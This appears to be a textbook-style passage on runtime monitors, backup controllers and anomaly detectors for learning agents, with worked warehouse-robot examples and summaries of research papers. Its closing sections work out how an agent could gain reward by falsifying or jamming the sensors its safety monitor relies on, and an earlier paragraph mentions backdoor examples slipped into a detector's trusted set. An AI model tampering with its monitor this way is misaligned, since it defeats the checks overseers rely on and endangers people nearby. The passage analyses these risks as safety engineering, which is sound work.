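One way to distinguish a faulty reading from a real change is to look for effects elsewhere. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses the principle that a real change can affect whatever depends on it, whereas a measurement error affects only the reading. For example, if a scale reads twice the usual weight for a crate, the robot's motors will work harder to lift it only if the crate really is heavier.

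*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical sensors. A change in a patient's heartbeat should appear in both the heart's electrical signal and the pulse, allowing for noise and delay. The benchmark includes sensor faults and real medical events so researchers can test whether a detector mistakes them for attacks. It also includes attacks that alter both signals consistently, leaving no disagreement between them for a detector to find.

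Reviewers can add false alarms to the set of trusted examples so that the detector stops flagging the new crates. But if a reviewer mistakes tampering for something harmless, the detector will learn to treat that kind of tampering as normal. Keenan and colleagues tested a version of this problem by putting backdoor examples into the trusted set. Their detector's performance declined only gradually as the share of backdoor examples rose to 5%.

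## Runtime verification and backup controllers

Runtime verification checks a running system against a rule that people wrote beforehand, whereas a learned anomaly detector infers normal behaviour from examples. The program that does the checking, called a runtime monitor, can either just report violations or hand control to a simpler backup controller.

### From a written rule to a monitor

A rule for the warehouse robot might be "after a failed camera check, drive no faster than 0.5 m/s until the check passes". The monitor for this rule only has to store whether the last check failed. At every step it updates that record and reports a violation if the last check failed and the robot is driving faster than 0.5 m/s. Monitors for longer rules work the same way but need more memory.

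*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's path, the states it passes through, from its trace, the observations that reach the monitor. The safety rule applies to the path, but the monitor receives only the trace. In the paper's example, a plane must keep a minimum distance from vehicles on the runway, and the monitor receives noisy estimates of the vehicles' positions. It therefore estimates the probability of a violation within the next few steps and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold. The method learns a range for each probability in its model and assumes the worst case within those ranges, so it is more likely to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

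An alarm that sounds only when a physical machine breaks a rule usually comes too late. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that a computer can suspend a program that breaks a rule, but a collision can't be undone. To keep a car one foot away from other cars, a monitor has to enforce a stricter rule about stopping distance.

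### Handing over to a backup controller

Engineers call the arrangement with a backup controller runtime assurance. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give a simple switching rule:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{agent}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } S_h \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

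Here $u$ is the command that reaches the motors, and $S_h$ is a set of states from which the system can still avoid a violation.

Suppose the robot is driving towards a rack at 2 m/s. The monitor checks its plans every half second, and the backup controller brakes at 2 m/s². A proposed action passes if the robot could carry it out for half a second and then still brake to a stop before the rack. For speed $v$, proposed acceleration $a$, interval $T$ and braking rate $B$, this takes a distance of

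$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}$$

| Proposed action | Distance in the half second | Distance to stop afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up at 1 m/s² | 1.13 m | 1.56 m | 2.69 m |
| Keep the same speed | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 2.00 m |
| Brake | 0.75 m | 0.25 m | 1.00 m |

At 2.4 m from the rack, the robot may keep its speed but not increase it. Half a second later it is 1.4 m away. Keeping its speed for another half second and then braking would take 2 m, so the backup controller brakes immediately, and the robot stops 0.4 m from the rack.

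This works like the constraint described at the start, except that a separate program, rather than the agent, judges the action. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes the shared basis of many methods as a monitor that overrides an agent's intended action whenever it cannot prove the action safe under a model of the environment.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton et al., 2020) proves two results about a method that replaces each unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent stays safe even while it is learning. If the learning algorithm would otherwise have found the policy with the highest reward, it now finds the safe policy with the highest reward. The agents never entered an unsafe state in tests in four simulated environments, including some where the highest reward required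 unsafe behaviour. A penalty for unsafe actions can't guarantee safety, because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

### What the guarantee assumes about the readings

The monitor in those tests received object positions from an image detector, and the proofs assume that the detector's error never exceeds a known distance.

In the rack example, suppose the robot's range sensor reads 0.5 m too far. When the rack is 1.9 m away, the sensor reads 2.4 m and the monitor lets the robot keep its speed. Half a second later, the rack is 0.9 m away and the sensor reads 1.4 m. The backup brakes, but it needs 1 m to stop, so the robot hits the rack at about 0.6 m/s even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed.

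If the designers had allowed for an error of up to 0.5 m, the monitor would have subtracted 0.5 m from every reading. The backup would then have braked half a second earlier, and the robot would have stopped 0.9 m from the rack. But a robot with an accurate sensor would also brake sooner than it needs to. An error of more than 0.5 m would still break the guarantee, whether wear or the agent itself caused it.

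### Checking the predictor with ModelPlex

The stopping distance also depends on a model of the robot, which might be wrong about the brakes or the floor. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) provides a way to check such models as the system runs. Once engineers have proved that a model of the system is safe, ModelPlex derives monitors from it, along with a proof that the monitors are correct.

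A controller monitor checks whether the model permits the controller's chosen action. After the action, a model monitor checks whether what happened is consistent with the model. As long as both checks pass, the safety proof applies to the real system and not only to the model.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller chooses a flow $f$, in litres per second, and will choose again within $\varepsilon$ seconds. If the tank holds at most $m$ litres and now contains $x$, the flow must satisfy

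$$f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and up to two seconds may pass between decisions. The controller monitor allows an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.4, the tank should contain 9.4 litres a second later. A reading of 9.7 means that the valve, the sensor or the model is wrong, so the model monitor's check fails and the backup controller closes the valve.

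The backup can do more about a bad decision than about a bad model. It can replace a forbidden command before the command has any effect, but the model monitor detects a mismatch only after the water has risen too fast. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety after a mismatch only if there is a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Without that limit, closing the valve is the best available response, but it isn't guaranteed to keep the system safe. Their 2018 paper extends the method to uncertain sensors and to motors that don't do exactly what the controller commands.

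A model monitor is a self-integrity check that is not part of the objective. It compares the readings with a prediction, so it also misses errors whose readings would be correct in another possible state of the world. When the range sensor reads 0.5 m too far, the reading still falls from 2.4 m to 1.4 m in half a second, as the model predicts at 2 m/s. The monitor therefore detects no error, and the robot hits the rack.

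### Scoring the predictor over time

ModelPlex checks whether an observation is possible under the model. Many predictors instead give probabilities, under which almost any single observation is possible. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such a predictor has done so far. In that paper, "alignment" means the fit between a model and the system it describes, not whether an AI shares its designers' goals.

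At every step, the monitor records the model's forecast and scores it against the next observation. One option is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. If the model gives a 90% chance that the camera will show a clear aisle, it scores $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ when the aisle is clear and $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$ when it isn't.

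The table shows the average score in two warehouses, one with busier aisles than the other.

| Forecast chance of a clear aisle | Aisle is clear 90% of the time | Aisle is clear 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correct forecast has the lowest average in each column, and in the busier warehouse the robot that always forecasts 90% does worse than a coin toss. The correct forecast's average is also higher in that warehouse because the aisles are harder to predict, so a score of 0.48 could come from a perfect predictor or a poor one. Henzinger and colleagues deal with this by also comparing two models on the same observations.

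The monitor reports an interval around the average score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the interval contains the true expected average at every step of the run, however long the run lasts. This is stronger than a guarantee for one chosen moment, so an operator can watch the monitor continuously and act at any time. With $\delta$ at 5%, the formula gives an interval of about ±0.42 after 100 correct forecasts in the quieter warehouse and ±0.08 after 1,000, which take under two minutes at ten forecasts a second.

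In tests on eight standard models, the comparison monitor identified badly corrupted versions after an average of 29 to 78 observations. Milder corruption was harder to detect, and in three of the eight cases the monitor still could not distinguish the corrupted model from the true one after 1,000 steps. The calculation takes about a quarter of a millisecond, even with a million possible outcomes.

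The guarantee covers only past forecasts, and Henzinger and colleagues note that without assumptions about the environment, a good record is little evidence of how well the model will do later. The average can also hide a new fault. Suppose the robot makes accurate forecasts for an hour in the quieter warehouse, and then the share of clear aisles drops to 60%. After another 1,000 forecasts, the average score has risen only from 0.18 to 0.19. Restarting the monitor every few minutes would reveal the change sooner but widen the intervals. Designers can also give more weight to the forecasts that matter most for safety.

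The method assumes that the monitor can fully observe the system's state. A robot with a dusty lens violates this assumption, but its predictor would still score very well once it had learned to expect the dusty picture.

### When agents learn to rely on the monitor

The discussion so far applies to any controller, but if an agent learns while the monitor is running, the monitor affects what it learns. In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to study this, with ten random seeds for each combination of task, learning algorithm, monitor and reward. The neural networks were small by today's standards and the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the study is one of the few that removed the monitor after training to see what the agents had learned.

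In the main tasks, a spacecraft had to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit that dropped as it approached. Some agents lost reward whenever the monitor intervened, and others didn't. The table shows the share of test runs that ended in a successful docking for agents trained with the PPO algorithm and a monitor that simulated the backup controller's path.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Monitor on | Monitor off |
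|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In 2D, the unpenalised agents had come to depend on the monitor, probably because of how the training data recorded interventions. When the backup replaced a reckless command, the data paired the agent's original command with the reward for the backup's safer action. The agent therefore learned that reckless commands were rewarded. The warehouse robot could learn in the same way to drive at racks and rely on the backup to brake.

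The penalty reduced this dependence in 2D but did not remove it. The penalised 3D agents did equally well with and without the monitor. Results also varied a lot between random seeds, so whether a particular agent became dependent was partly luck.

Success rates can hide the problem. With a different monitor, which used a predefined safe set, unpenalised agents in the 2D task docked successfully 85% of the time with the monitor on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke the safety limits about 155 times per run, compared with 1.2 times for penalised agents and 132 for agents trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty. The unpenalised agents had trained entirely under an enforced speed limit and had not learned to keep to it themselves.

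An alternative is to record the backup's command in the training data instead of the agent's. Agents trained that way never docked in this 2D task. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the agents saw too little variety near the limits to improve.

Across all the experiments, the most reliable agents trained without a monitor and lost reward for actual violations. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For training on real machines, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a monitor and penalizing the agent when it intervenes. This is evidence for including the monitor's verdict in the objective, at least when the agent cannot affect the monitor.

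In *Learning When to Act* (May 2026), Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues combined a runtime monitor with a backup controller. They trained agents to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone. At each decision, the agent chooses a command and how long to hold it before looking again. If the monitor predicts that the system will cross a safety limit, the backup controller takes over and looks again after the shortest interval. Each override reduces the agent's reward by 100.

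They compared this with a method that dropped the override and kept an adjustable penalty based on the same prediction. With the penalty alone, the violation rate reached up to 35.4%, even for the best saved version of each agent, while agents with the override had no violations. Agents with the override could also hold their commands for longer. Haroon and colleagues think this is because a soft penalty makes an agent hedge, whereas the override lets it commit to long intervals.

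On a more complicated drone, both methods avoided violations. The proof for the backup controller didn't cover this drone, because the backup could become unstable even at the shortest interval. The trained agent never triggered the override in the tests, so it avoided violations because of what it had learned rather than because of the guarantee.

Haroon and colleagues also trained agents without the monitor, and these agents had to look more often. But they removed the override and its penalty together, so the comparison can't show which mattered, or whether agents trained with both come to depend on the override.

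### Using the monitor's measure as a reward

Some designs change the objective only after a check fails. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proposed justified speculative control, which uses both ModelPlex monitors. While the model monitor passes, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. When the model monitor fails, the safety proof no longer applies, so the agent may try any action.

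They tested this on a simulated car that had to follow another car without hitting or losing it. They trained each agent for 100,000 steps, then ran it from 12,848 starting positions.

| Training method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The monitored agent never crashed, as the proof guarantees when the model is accurate, but it lost the leading car from 96% of the starting positions. The monitor only prevented crashes, so the agent had to learn the rest of the task itself and had mostly failed to do so.

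Fulton and Platzer then disturbed the car's position at random, so that the model was sometimes wrong. In a second version of the method, whenever the model monitor failed, the agent's objective changed to reducing the distance between its current state and the states consistent with the model. The reward then depended on a score based on this distance, rather than on the monitor's pass or fail result alone.

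| Disturbance setting | Crashes with the original method | Crashes when returning to the model is the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The differences are small, and Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary. The design is a hybrid because the check becomes part of the objective only when it fails. Returning to familiar conditions is sensible in an emergency, and the change to the objective is temporary, so this version gives the agent less reason to avoid unfamiliar places in general. But during the emergency, a robot could reduce its score by driving back to a smooth floor or by making its sensors show one.

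Both versions also carry an unusual risk, because a failed check removes restrictions. Suppose the controller monitor makes the warehouse robot slow down near racks. If the robot could jam a wheel sensor, its readings would no longer fit the model, and the original method would let it drive at any speed. A robot with a backup controller would gain nothing by jamming the sensor, because the failed check would stop it.

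*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with several candidate models. The program discards any candidate that observations contradict, and the agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining one. The safety guarantee holds as long as one candidate is accurate. The agent also has an incentive to look for evidence against the most cautious models, because ruling them out allows it more actions.

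That is useful if the evidence is sound. But a single false reading could permanently eliminate the correct model, just as dust on a sensor could eliminate the correct utility function in value reinforcement learning.

Other researchers build the monitor into the objective from the start. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) turns a written rule into a monitor that computes how well the system has satisfied the rule so far, and gives the agent that value as its reward. The paper proves that the value is correct for the trace the monitor receives. But an agent that can alter the trace can still raise its reward without satisfying the rule in the world.

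### An outside monitor is still part of the agent's world

Hunt and colleagues describe their monitor as wrapping the environment in a safety check. The agent can still have a reason to influence the monitor, as it can with an alarm that brings a technician, because it loses time with each override.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each two-minute delivery, and each unnecessary stop by the backup controller delays it by ten seconds. Each stop then reduces its reward by about 0.08. By making the monitor's range sensor overstate distances, the robot could prevent 1,000 such stops and gain about 83. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.4 per intervention, the robot could gain about 483.

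So the penalty that discourages an agent from relying on its monitor also gives the agent nearly six times as much reason to disable the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues couldn't observe this effect because their agents couldn't alter the monitor or its readings. As with any shared sensor, the robot has less reason to falsify the readings if it also uses them to steer.

Designers can reduce the incentive by making interventions disrupt the agent's task less. Some monitors make the smallest change to the agent's command that keeps the system safe, instead of switching to a backup. The robot near the rack would lose less time because it would slow down a little at first instead of braking to a stop. But Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained with these monitors generally performed worse in the long run, perhaps because the constant small corrections gave them less varied experience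 to learn from.
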